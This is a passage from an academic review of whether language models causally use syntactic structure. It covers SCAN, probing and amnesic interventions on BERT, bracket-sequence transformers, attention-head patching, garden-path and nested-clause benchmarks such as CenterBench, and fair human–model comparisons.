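Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complicated role scheme might explain why similar networks fail on other SCAN splits, since systematic generalization may require simpler, more compositional roles. They did not test this explanation. Their experiments cover only the random split, so any prediction about longer commands is an inference from the rules they found.

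The rules have no roles for a third subcommand. In "jump and walk after run", which SCAN's grammar does not allow, the rules for "and" and "after" would both apply and assign conflicting roles to the same words. A network with this scheme should therefore fail on such commands, even if it handled every two-part command perfectly. It should also fail on subcommands of more than four words, because some words would be in positions the rules do not distinguish.

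Encoding a tree would not automatically solve this problem, because a network that learned a separate vector for each position in the tree would have no vector for positions deeper than those in training. It would need to build the vector for a deep position from the steps that lead there, such as "left branch, then right branch".

The prediction also does not carry over directly to SCAN's length split, which reserves commands with long outputs for testing. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, so it is in the test set. "Turn around left thrice" has the same number of words but needs only 12 actions, so it is in the training set. Training on this split would cover all the same word positions, so missing roles would not explain a network's failure. The decoder could instead fail because it has never produced such a long output.

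The "jump" split is another reason not to extend the formula beyond the commands it was fitted to. An encoder that built its vectors by combining any word with any role could encode "jump" in a new position as easily as "walk", yet Lake and Baroni's networks almost always failed on these commands. The formula describes the encoder's vectors for familiar kinds of commands, and Soulos and colleagues note that it is still unknown how the network's weights compute them. Applying ROLE to networks trained on the "jump" split could show whether the encoder fails to put "jump" into the right roles or the decoder fails to use it there.

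## Causal use: whether the encoded structure predicts and drives the output

When Soulos and colleagues replaced "twice" with "thrice" inside a SCAN network's vector, the output changed to match, which is evidence of causal use. A probe can only show that the structure is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the vectors.

Researchers can also check whether models with more decodable syntax do better on grammar tests. This is easier than an intervention because it doesn't require changing a model's internals, but it can't replace one. Better-trained models might score higher on both measures even if the decoded syntax had no effect on their outputs. And if every model encoded enough syntax to pass the test, there might be no correlation even though they all used it.

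### Decoding scores and grammar scores across models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for this correlation in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts an acceptable sentence with a nearly identical unacceptable one, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

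For each model, they trained three probes to recover dependency trees from newspaper text. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and another was a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors. The third, a head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links. Agarwal and colleagues then applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences and fitted the line

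y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where x is the share of links a probe recovers from a model, y is the model's BLiMP accuracy and ε is the error. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy the probe scores explain, and can fall slightly below zero when they explain nothing.

| Probe | Adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.035 | 0.157 |
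| Head-word | −0.033 | 0.998 |

Probe scores explained at most about 5 percent of the differences between models, and none of the relationships was statistically significant. Scores from the structural probe explained less than 1 percent even for subject-verb agreement, where syntax should matter most.

The exception was agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, where two of the probes explained 27 and 36 percent of the variation. However, Agarwal and colleagues had also trained a control probe to recover how similar in meaning two words of the same part of speech are. This probe had nothing to do with sentence structure, yet it predicted how well models handled irregular verb forms. A single correlation between a syntax probe and a grammar test may therefore have little to do with syntax.

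A score for the whole tree could also hide a real relationship, because most links in a sentence are irrelevant to what its pair tests. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers looked only at the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the structural probe got the link right and the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60 percent of cases, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would differ.

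These results are a good reason not to substitute probe scores for tests of a model's grammar. But they don't show that models ignore syntax, and Agarwal and colleagues note that they made no causal interventions. Some of the mismatches may also come from the probe, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes often link a verb to the wrong noun when another noun intervenes.

### A measure that predicted generalization

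An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, did find a relationship between vectors and performance. They trained small transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN, and measured how well they could calculate the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. For a modifier m, such as "twice", and a word e, such as "jump", this homomorphism error is

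HE = average of d(Φ(m(e)), ⋆ₘ(Φ(e)))

where Φ gives the model's vector, ⋆ₘ is a function that learns to imitate the effect of the modifier, and d is the mean squared difference. The error is low if "twice" changes the vectors of different words in a consistent way.

An and Du added up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", to the training commands. As they added more, the error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new, mostly longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent. A curve fitted to the averages for each amount of noise had an R² of 0.73.

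A relationship is much easier to find in An and Du's setting than in Agarwal and colleagues'. Agarwal and colleagues' 32 models differed in design, size and training data, while An and Du's were nearly identical except for the amount of noise. The noise could have damaged the vectors and the accuracy separately, which would produce a correlation without either causing the other. The correlation also spans only about five points of accuracy. When An and Du instead varied the number of layers from one to ten, neither measure changed much.

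They then added the error to the training objective, so that training minimized

L = L_CE + λ · HE

where L_CE is the ordinary prediction loss, λ sets the weight of the extra term, and HE is averaged over two of the model's layers. This reduced the error and improved accuracy on new commands (p = 0.023, with five random seeds). An and Du describe the improvement as causal. It is evidence that the extra training term helps, but the term can affect all the weights, so the experiment does not show that the finished network uses more regular vectors to produce its answers.

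Defining a phrase's vector as the average of its word vectors is also a problem. The function learned in the training experiment receives both word vectors as input, so it could learn to average them regardless of how the model represents commands.

### Removing a property from BERT's vectors

To test causal use directly, researchers have to change a trained model's vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

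They began with a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. The probe relies on certain directions in the space of vectors. To remove a direction w of length 1 from a vector h, they calculated

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and a probe that relied on the first number can no longer predict the property. BERT may encode the same property in other directions, so they trained a new probe on what remained and removed its directions. They repeated this until a probe's accuracy was within about a point of that from always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

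Removing any direction from a vector can make a model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the final layer of the smaller BERT model when the word to be predicted was hidden. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 57 percent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
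|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Dependency type | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Part of speech matters for word prediction, especially for grammatical words. Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on words like "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while its accuracy on nouns fell from 43 to 34 percent. In inspected sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

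Phrase boundaries were just as easy to decode, but removing them lowered accuracy by only about one point. This is the study's clearest case of structure that a probe can find but the model hardly uses at that stage. BERT may have used it earlier, since removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect, though the effect was still small for the start of a phrase.

The result for dependency types does not show whether BERT uses them. The smaller BERT model's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions erased all the information in them. In another version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions. Accuracy fell from 94 to 7 percent, but removing random directions lowered it to 12 percent. They conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but nearly all of this drop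 could come from the general damage done by removing so many directions.

Their method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can partly rebuild what it removes. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They therefore advise caution in drawing causal conclusions from their results.

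### Changing the parse

Changing a property's value is a sharper test than removing the property. Damage to the vectors can make predictions worse, but it is unlikely to shift those predictions consistently toward what a different parse requires.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses relative clause boundaries when it predicts a verb's number. In "The lawyer who the doctors trust is happy", with "is" hidden, the missing verb comes after the relative clause, so it should agree with "lawyer". If it belonged inside the clause, it would agree with "doctors" and be plural. If a model uses the clause boundary, altering the verb's vector to mark it as inside the clause should therefore make the model more likely to predict "are".

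Ravfogel and colleagues changed how BERT's vectors encoded the boundaries of relative clauses while trying to leave everything else intact. They found that BERT models of several sizes use these boundaries when predicting words, in a way that fits English grammar. What they learned from one type of relative clause also applied to other types to a considerable extent, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses as a general category.

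*What if This Modified That?* (2021), by Tucker, Qian and Levy, applied the same idea to whole parse trees. "The lawyer knew the judge and the doctor were late" means the lawyer knew that both were late. With "was", only the doctor was late, and the lawyer was acquainted with the judge. If the verb is hidden, both parses are possible. Tucker and colleagues changed BERT's vectors so that a probe would recover one parse or the other, and measured how the probabilities of singular and plural verbs changed.

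The results depended on the probe. With a three-layer probe for distances in the tree, the plural parse raised the probability of plural words, and in most of BERT's layers it did so more than the singular parse. Distance probes with several layers worked better than a linear one. A probe for depth in the tree did not produce consistent changes. Someone who tried only the depth probe might have concluded that BERT does not use syntax here.

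Changing a vector according to a probe could fail to affect the model's output because a model can store the same information in more than one place. Suppose two numbers in a vector both encode whether the subject is plural. The probe may rely on the first while the model's later layers use the second, so changing only the first would have no effect on the output.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes a dropout probe for cases where a model's vectors hold several copies of the same syntactic information. Training hides a random part of the vectors in each batch, so the probe has to learn to use every part that carries this information. An intervention based on the probe should then change all the copies, including any that the model uses. Negative results from ordinary probes are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use syntax, because the intervention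 may have changed the wrong copy.

### Bracket sequences

In English, researchers have to guess which structural information a model needs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) avoids this by training transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. After "([{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

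The basic models had two layers with one attention head each, and learned sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98 percent of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. The researchers looked inside the models for information about the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the tree, and the top of the stack.

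Probes could decode all three, but not equally well. One identified the type of bracket at the top of the stack with 100 percent accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance. The distance probe's errors were larger than those from always predicting the average distance, so distance was decodable only in a loose sense.

#### Removing depth and distance

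Removing the directions that encode depth had no effect on accuracy in four harder versions of the task, where a probe could decode depth well. The table compares the effects of removing distance-related directions and the same number of random directions in the basic model. The vectors have 64 dimensions, and the changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
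|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −19.7 ± 16.9 |
| 4 | −0.6 ± 1.7 | −30.1 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | −1.5 ± 2.8 | −48.5 ± 25.8 |
| 16 | −31.6 ± 44.7 | −62.5 ± 26.2 |
| 32 | −45.8 ± 45.8 | −75.1 ± 22.0 |

Removing up to eight distance directions barely affected performance. Sharma and colleagues argue that the full table rules out the possibility that the model uses distance but spreads it over many dimensions, because removing random directions always did more damage. This conclusion seems too strong, since removing 16 distance directions lowered performance by 32 points on average, with very large variation.

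The researchers measured whether the model chose the right type of closing bracket, which does not depend on depth. Depth matters for other predictions, because a sequence can end only when no brackets are open, and at the maximum depth the next bracket has to be a closing one. The model may use depth for these predictions without affecting the accuracy the researchers measured.

#### Blocking attention

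The researchers tested the top of the stack by blocking attention connections. At a closing bracket, the second layer directs at least about 98 percent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this one connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 points in the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random one lowered it by 1.4 points. A random connection usually carries very little attention, so some difference was inevitable, but losing nearly all accuracy shows that the model depends on the connection to the matching bracket.

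They then located the step more precisely with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing bracket, then restored values from the original run at the position of the closing bracket. Restoring them before the second layer's attention step corrected none of the errors, and restoring them afterward corrected all of them. The failure before the attention step is the informative result. Sharma and colleagues point out that the design guarantees full recovery after that step, because everything later depends only on the restored values.

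#### What the removal missed

Two further tests in the paper's appendix complicate its conclusion that the model relies on attention and not on the decoded directions. In one, the researchers removed the directions that encode the top bracket's type from the vectors, which had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. They take this to mean that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention but not in these vectors. But the output layer gets its information from the final vectors, so they must still have contained the bracket's type. The removal probably left other copies of the type intact, and removing the distance directions may likewise have left other copies of distance.

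In the other test, they removed the decoded directions from the values that determine where the second layer attends. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention step probably uses the decoded information, even though removing it from the vectors themselves had little effect. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

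The study therefore gives strong evidence that the model needs to retrieve the matching bracket, and weaker evidence that it finds the bracket without using depth or distance. The mechanism can also vary between models, since another training run reached similar accuracy by retrieving the bracket in the first layer.

#### Subject-verb agreement

Sharma and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with simple English sentences in which up to three nouns came between subject and verb. The transformers chose the right verb form more than 99 percent of the time. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth run required blocking it in both layers.

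They argue that high accuracy with any number of intervening nouns rules out a positional shortcut. It rules out agreement with the nearest noun, but if the subject was always the first noun, as the description of the sentences suggests, a model could still find it by position alone. Blocking the connection shows that the model uses the subject, but not how the model identifies it.

### Attention heads shared by different constructions

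Larger models trained on ordinary text also contain components with causal effects on syntax. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* examined five Pythia and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, using sentences in which a word such as "who" stands for something missing later. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs another word, such as "her".

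The researchers used activation patching to copy values between the sentences in such pairs, one component at a time, and measured how far the prediction moved from "her" toward a period or the reverse. In the smallest Pythia model, three attention heads had large effects. The same heads mattered in seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared", and in 20 naturally occurring sentences. Sentences about capital cities showed a different pattern even though the related words were similarly far apart, so the heads were not simply connecting distant words.

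The researchers then amplified these heads' outputs. This improved accuracy on most of the BLiMP sets that test such constructions, except those where the model already did very well. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sentences with a phrase or clause between the subject and verb. The heads may therefore help with structural relationships in general.

The same approach found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which English allows in "No student has ever left" but not in "The student has ever left". The most important components differed between constructions. These words depend on meaning as well as structure. Causal evidence for one part of syntax therefore does not justify a claim about syntax as a whole.

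The paper also compared activation patching with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in a model's vectors to change. The learned directions worked less well on sentences with new words and templates, while activation patching gave consistent results. Learned interventions can overfit, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

### From one task to another

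A model that causally uses a syntactic structure in one task may not use it in another. Strengthening the corresponding heads in a small Gemma model, for example, barely improved its HANS accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues found that BERT uses relative clause boundaries to predict words, but the 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI rejected only about a third of the invalid HANS hypotheses that involve relative clauses.

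These findings are compatible because fine-tuning changes BERT's weights and adds a new output layer. To find out whether the fine-tuned copies still encode the boundaries without using them, researchers would have to intervene on those copies and measure how their entailment predictions change.

Graichen and colleagues found in their review that such interventions are still uncommon. Of the 140 articles in the review that examined models' internal mechanisms, 79 percent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but this figure reflects the articles' own conclusions, and positive results are more likely to be published. The articles used more than 80 methods. When the reviewers sorted them by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine, so the reviewers could not say which kinds of syntax transformers use causally.

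## Competence and performance: where large models and people depart from structure

People also fail to use structure they know. Most readers easily understand "The teacher that the student liked sat", but lose track in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", which puts one relative clause inside another. Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. On this view, readers who get lost in the second sentence still know how relative clauses work, and paper and more time would help them, just as they would help someone who knows how to multiply but can't multiply two long numbers in their head.

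The same explanation could apply to a language model, but only if the model follows the rule in easy cases and something specific interferes in harder ones. It does not fit BERT's errors about the doctor and the lawyer, because a five-word sentence is well within the capacity of a model that can process hundreds of words at once.

### Lingering misreadings in people

A sentence can mislead readers without deep nesting. In "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", readers first take the violin to be what Jerry played, then find that it is the subject of "gathered". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, because its beginning leads readers to the wrong parse. In 2001, the psychologist Kiel Christianson and colleagues asked people questions about such sentences. Readers generally understood that the violin gathered dust, but often still said that Jerry played it, even though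 no single parse of the sentence supports both answers.

Fernanda Ferreira, one of Christianson's coauthors, and others explain this as good-enough processing. In their account, people often settle for an interpretation that serves their purpose, based partly on what is plausible, without completing the parse. People therefore use shallow heuristics too, and their performance is more than correct rules with occasional slips.

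However, Jerry may well have played that violin at some other time, so "yes" could be a reasonable guess. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tried to separate guesses from misparses. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked whether the man hunted the deer. They counted only "no" as correct, although they acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". People said "no" 13 percent of the time, and only 19 percent after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading beginning. Most people who said "yes" were therefore probably guessing from plausibility rather than misparsing the sentence.

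Verbs like "wash" give better evidence of misparsing. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so it is wrong to say that he washed the dog. With these verbs, the garden-path order clearly led to more errors. People also made fewer errors when the noun was an unlikely object, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", and plausibility had a larger effect than clause order.

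### Models on the same sentences

The same three researchers then tested people and 31 models on seven difficult structures in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). The table shows accuracy in percent for people and for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, at low and high reasoning effort. The first four structures are garden paths.

| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
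|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 19 | 45 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 30 | 45 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 42 | 65 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32 | 98 | 98 |
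| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28 | 83 | 82 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 37 | 100 | 99 |

With little reasoning, GPT-5 did far better than people on nested clauses but had trouble with garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses strain working memory, which models have more of than people, while garden paths require a reader to discard an interpretation. More reasoning removed most of GPT-5's errors on garden paths, but it often made smaller models worse.

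The 98 percent score on nested clauses is weaker evidence of parsing than it seems, because the question is always about the innermost clause. In the example, the answer is the noun just before "that the student liked", so a positional heuristic would find it.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) found a possible reason why 24 open models have trouble with garden paths. These transformers read from left to right, so they compute the vectors for "the deer" before they reach "ran" and never revise them. After a garden-path sentence, the models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as the object of its verb. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

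In nine of the models, Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted". This removed 63 percent of the effect on average, and nearly all of it in the two largest models. Replacing the vectors for the words after "the deer" left the effect intact. So the abandoned parse stays in the model's vectors and influences later text. But sentences with a stronger effect did not lead to more wrong answers about who hunted what, so the effect does not yet explain the models' comprehension errors.

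### Deeper nesting and implausible sentences

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked whether models rely more on plausibility as sentences become more deeply nested. Their benchmark, CenterBench, contains 360 sentences with one to six relative clauses, each inside the one before. Half describe plausible events and half do not:

| Relative clauses | Plausible | Implausible |
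|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat that the mouse evaded pounced. | The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted. |
| 2 | The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over. | The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied. |

In every sentence, the first noun is the subject of the last verb, the second noun is the subject of the second-to-last verb, and so on. To make the implausible sentences, the researchers listed typical actions for each noun, then gave each noun one of the next noun's actions. With a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, the doctor patrols, the police officer cross-examines and the lawyer diagnoses. A model that used only the structure would do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences.

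The CenterBench paper tested six models, namely Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of each. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced them. CenterBench has 9,720 questions, with six types for each noun. The table uses the sentence "The dog that the mailman startled barked". Its last column shows how many percentage points better the three models without reasoning did on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. The fifth figure follows from the paper's other averages.

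| Difficulty | Question | Expected answer | Advantage on plausible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | What did the dog do? | barked | 27.6 |
| Easy | Who startled the dog? | the mailman | 15.1 |
| Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 | 5.0 |
| Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | 1.8 |
| Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog | about 9 |
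| Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked | −5.6 |

Plausibility mattered most on the easy questions, where its effect grew with depth:

| Relative clauses | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | −1.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 21.9 | 25.5 |

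Claude's accuracy on easy questions fell from 99 to 81 percent on plausible sentences and from 95 to 43 percent on implausible ones. In all three models, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences widened as the number of relative clauses rose to four. Beyond four, the gap mostly leveled off, though it narrowed in Gemini.

Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. They describe each figure as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type. Claude's figure is hard to reconcile with their tables, where its average gap is about 8 points and its gaps on medium and hard questions average close to zero. The 26.8 may be the difference between two medians, one for each kind of sentence. Either way, it does not describe a general gap across question types.

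The pattern reverses for the last question type, where accuracy is 20.4 percent on implausible sentences and 14.8 percent on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that familiar associations lead models to wrong answers about consequences. But the hard questions may be difficult for reasons unrelated to nesting. Even for plausible sentences with a single relative clause, Claude answered fewer than half of the hard questions correctly, compared with 99 percent of the easy ones.

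### Why the gap widens

The researchers think the models abandon structure for plausibility where the gap widens. The results for sentences with one relative clause support part of this, because the models could follow the structure even when it described something odd. With more clauses, they did much better when the structurally correct answer was also the plausible one.

But a model could produce a widening gap without changing its strategy. Suppose that it works out the structure with probability s and otherwise guesses from plausibility. Let a guess be right with probability a for plausible sentences and b for implausible ones. The gap is then

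(1 − s)(a − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a model that finds the structure 95 percent of the time scores 99 percent on plausible sentences and 96 percent on implausible ones. If deeper nesting lowers that rate, s, to 40 percent, the scores become 88 and 52 percent. These are close to Claude's actual scores on easy questions with one relative clause (99 and 95) and with four (87 and 53). The model guesses the same way at both depths but more often when nesting is deeper, so near-perfect scores on short sentences would hide its reliance on plausibility.

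The wording may also contribute to the gap. The implausible sentences use different and often longer verbs, such as "delivered mail to" and "took food orders from". When several come in a row, it is harder to tell where one ends and the next begins, and this gets worse with depth. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they also changed how often the nouns and verbs occur together, but argue that this is part of what makes a sentence plausible. That argument does not apply to verb length. A better control would keep the same verbs and change only which noun performs which action.

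Scoring could explain a little of the gap. The researchers checked the automatic scores for the plausible sentences by hand and corrected the 1.05 percent that were wrong, mostly on questions about what someone did. Even if all the errors had been on those questions, correcting them would have changed the score for that question type by only about 6 points, and the gap is 27.6 points.

### What written reasoning changes

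A model writing out intermediate steps is a little like a person working on paper. With six relative clauses, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions about implausible sentences from 43 to 92 percent and reduced the gap from 38 points to 3. This is consistent with a performance limit, because the model could usually find the structure when it was able to reason through intermediate steps.

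The improvement was less complete in the other models. Reasoning reduced the same gap from 22 to 10 points in Gemini and from 26 to 21 in DeepSeek. On medium questions, Claude's gap grew from about −2 to 13 points.

The reasoning traces, the text models write before answering, suggest how plausibility interferes. Parsed correctly, one sentence means that a photographer seats a police officer, who photographs a teacher, who reads a mailman his rights. Asked who read the mailman his rights, Gemini wrote that the police officer had read the teacher's rights, concluded that nobody had read the mailman's, and gave no answer. Police officers read people their rights, so a plausibility heuristic would lead to this mistake. Claude worked through the clauses in order and correctly answered "the teacher". DeepSeek gave the same answer, but only after 3,498 tokens (units of text) of circular reasoning,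 compared with Claude's 601.

Another example is less convincing. The expected number of entities in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case" was three. Every reasoning model answered four because it counted the case. The researchers attribute this to overthinking or overconfidence, but a careful reader might also count the case. The traces are only a few selected examples, and a model's written explanation may not match the computation behind its answer.

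### Grammar as a shallow cue

In CenterBench, plausibility is the shallow cue that competes with structure, but grammatical form can also be a shallow cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical templates, which are sequences of word classes such as adverb, verb, noun. If geography questions often share a template, a model could learn to associate that template with geography and pay less attention to what the words mean. In the paper's main illustration, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

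To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples of related pairs, such as a place and its country. Each type of relation had its own template, with wording that gave no hint of the subject. Pairs involving countries, for instance, appeared in sentences of the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then changed the words of the template, or used a template from another subject area. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights:

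| Change to the wording | Template from the same subject (%) | Template from another subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

The model still completed the pair when antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence, but often failed when a sentence with nearly the same meaning used another subject's template. It had clearly learned to rely on form. A combination of the template and familiar wording fits the results better than the template alone, because random words in the same template reduced accuracy to 13 percent.

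Shaib and colleagues also report signs of this in models they did not train. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short messages with synonyms substituted, its accuracy was 69 percent for familiar templates and 36 percent for others. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording and unfamiliar if it had failed, so some drop was inevitable whatever the cause. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm its training data, not because of this selection. They did not test reasoning models.

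A model must detect some grammatical information even to rely on templates, so sensitivity to syntax is not enough to show that the model uses syntax to work out meaning.

### Fair comparisons between people and models

CenterBench also compares models with people, but the comparison is too small to support the conclusion that their errors differ. Twenty-four volunteers each answered six questions about one sentence, so each combination of depth and plausibility had only one sentence and 18 answers. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83, 67, 39 and 72 percent with one, two, three and four relative clauses. People are unlikely to find four nested clauses easier than three, so the increase probably reflects the particular sentences or volunteers.

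In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people and machines may behave differently because of constraints that affect only one of them, and that researchers should match those constraints before inferring a difference in ability. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, people saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. The models had the whole sentence and examples of the task, though not of the difficult structures. These differences, which a larger sample would not remove, may partly explain the models' advantage on nested clauses.

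Unequal test conditions can also favor people. Lakretz and coauthors found that people did better than transformers on the hardest sentences with nested agreement. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When he added a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have started at chance on the difficult sentences.

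This does not settle what the models know, because a few examples, like the swapped sentences in BERT's training data, could either help a model use a rule it already has or give it a shortcut for sentences of the same shape. Human practice has the same problem, so the problem does not justify denying practice only to models. CenterBench gave its models detailed rules for writing answers but no worked examples, so its scores may underestimate what the models could do.

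### Telling a performance limit from a heuristic

Low accuracy is compatible with either explanation, but the two predict different patterns of error:

| Observation | Performance limit | Shallow heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentences where the cue and the structure conflict | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
| Longer or more deeply nested sentences | More errors, even without a misleading cue | Errors mainly where the cue misleads |
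| Wrong answers | Varied | The answer that the cue predicts |
| More time or written steps | Fewer errors | Little improvement if the model keeps using the cue |

BERT's errors on HANS match the last column, whereas people erred there about equally often on valid and invalid hypotheses. On CenterBench, Claude followed the structure in short sentences and recovered with written reasoning, as a performance limit predicts, but plausibility strongly affected its accuracy when it had to answer a deeply nested question directly. People show the same combination in good-enough processing, where a heuristic takes over when parsing becomes too difficult.

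If a model answers correctly only when it writes out its reasoning, this shows that it can find the structure. It doesn't show that its wrong direct answers were failed attempts to find it, because the model may use a different method when it writes out its steps.

The models' wrong answers would be more informative than their accuracy, and CenterBench makes them easy to classify. Each odd action in an implausible sentence normally fits another noun in the same sentence, so a model relying on plausibility should wrongly name that noun when asked who did the action. A model that had only lost track of the nesting would spread its errors over several nouns. Madhusudan and colleagues report how often the models were right, but not how often their wrong answers were the plausible ones.

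## What a behavioral failure shows about symbolic structure

When a model fails a test such as HANS, it is tempting to conclude that it does not use sentence structure, even if probes find that structure in its vectors. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's vectors fit structure S.
2. A model that used S would pass test T.
3. The model fails T.
4. Therefore, the model does not use S.

For BERT, S could be the parse tree and T the HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

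The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone, but the premise about fit affects what it means. If the vectors encode S, the model has information that it doesn't use, and a small change in training might be enough to make the model use it. If the vectors don't encode S, the conclusion is still true, but only because the model doesn't have that information.

### Fit on the right sentences, to the right structure

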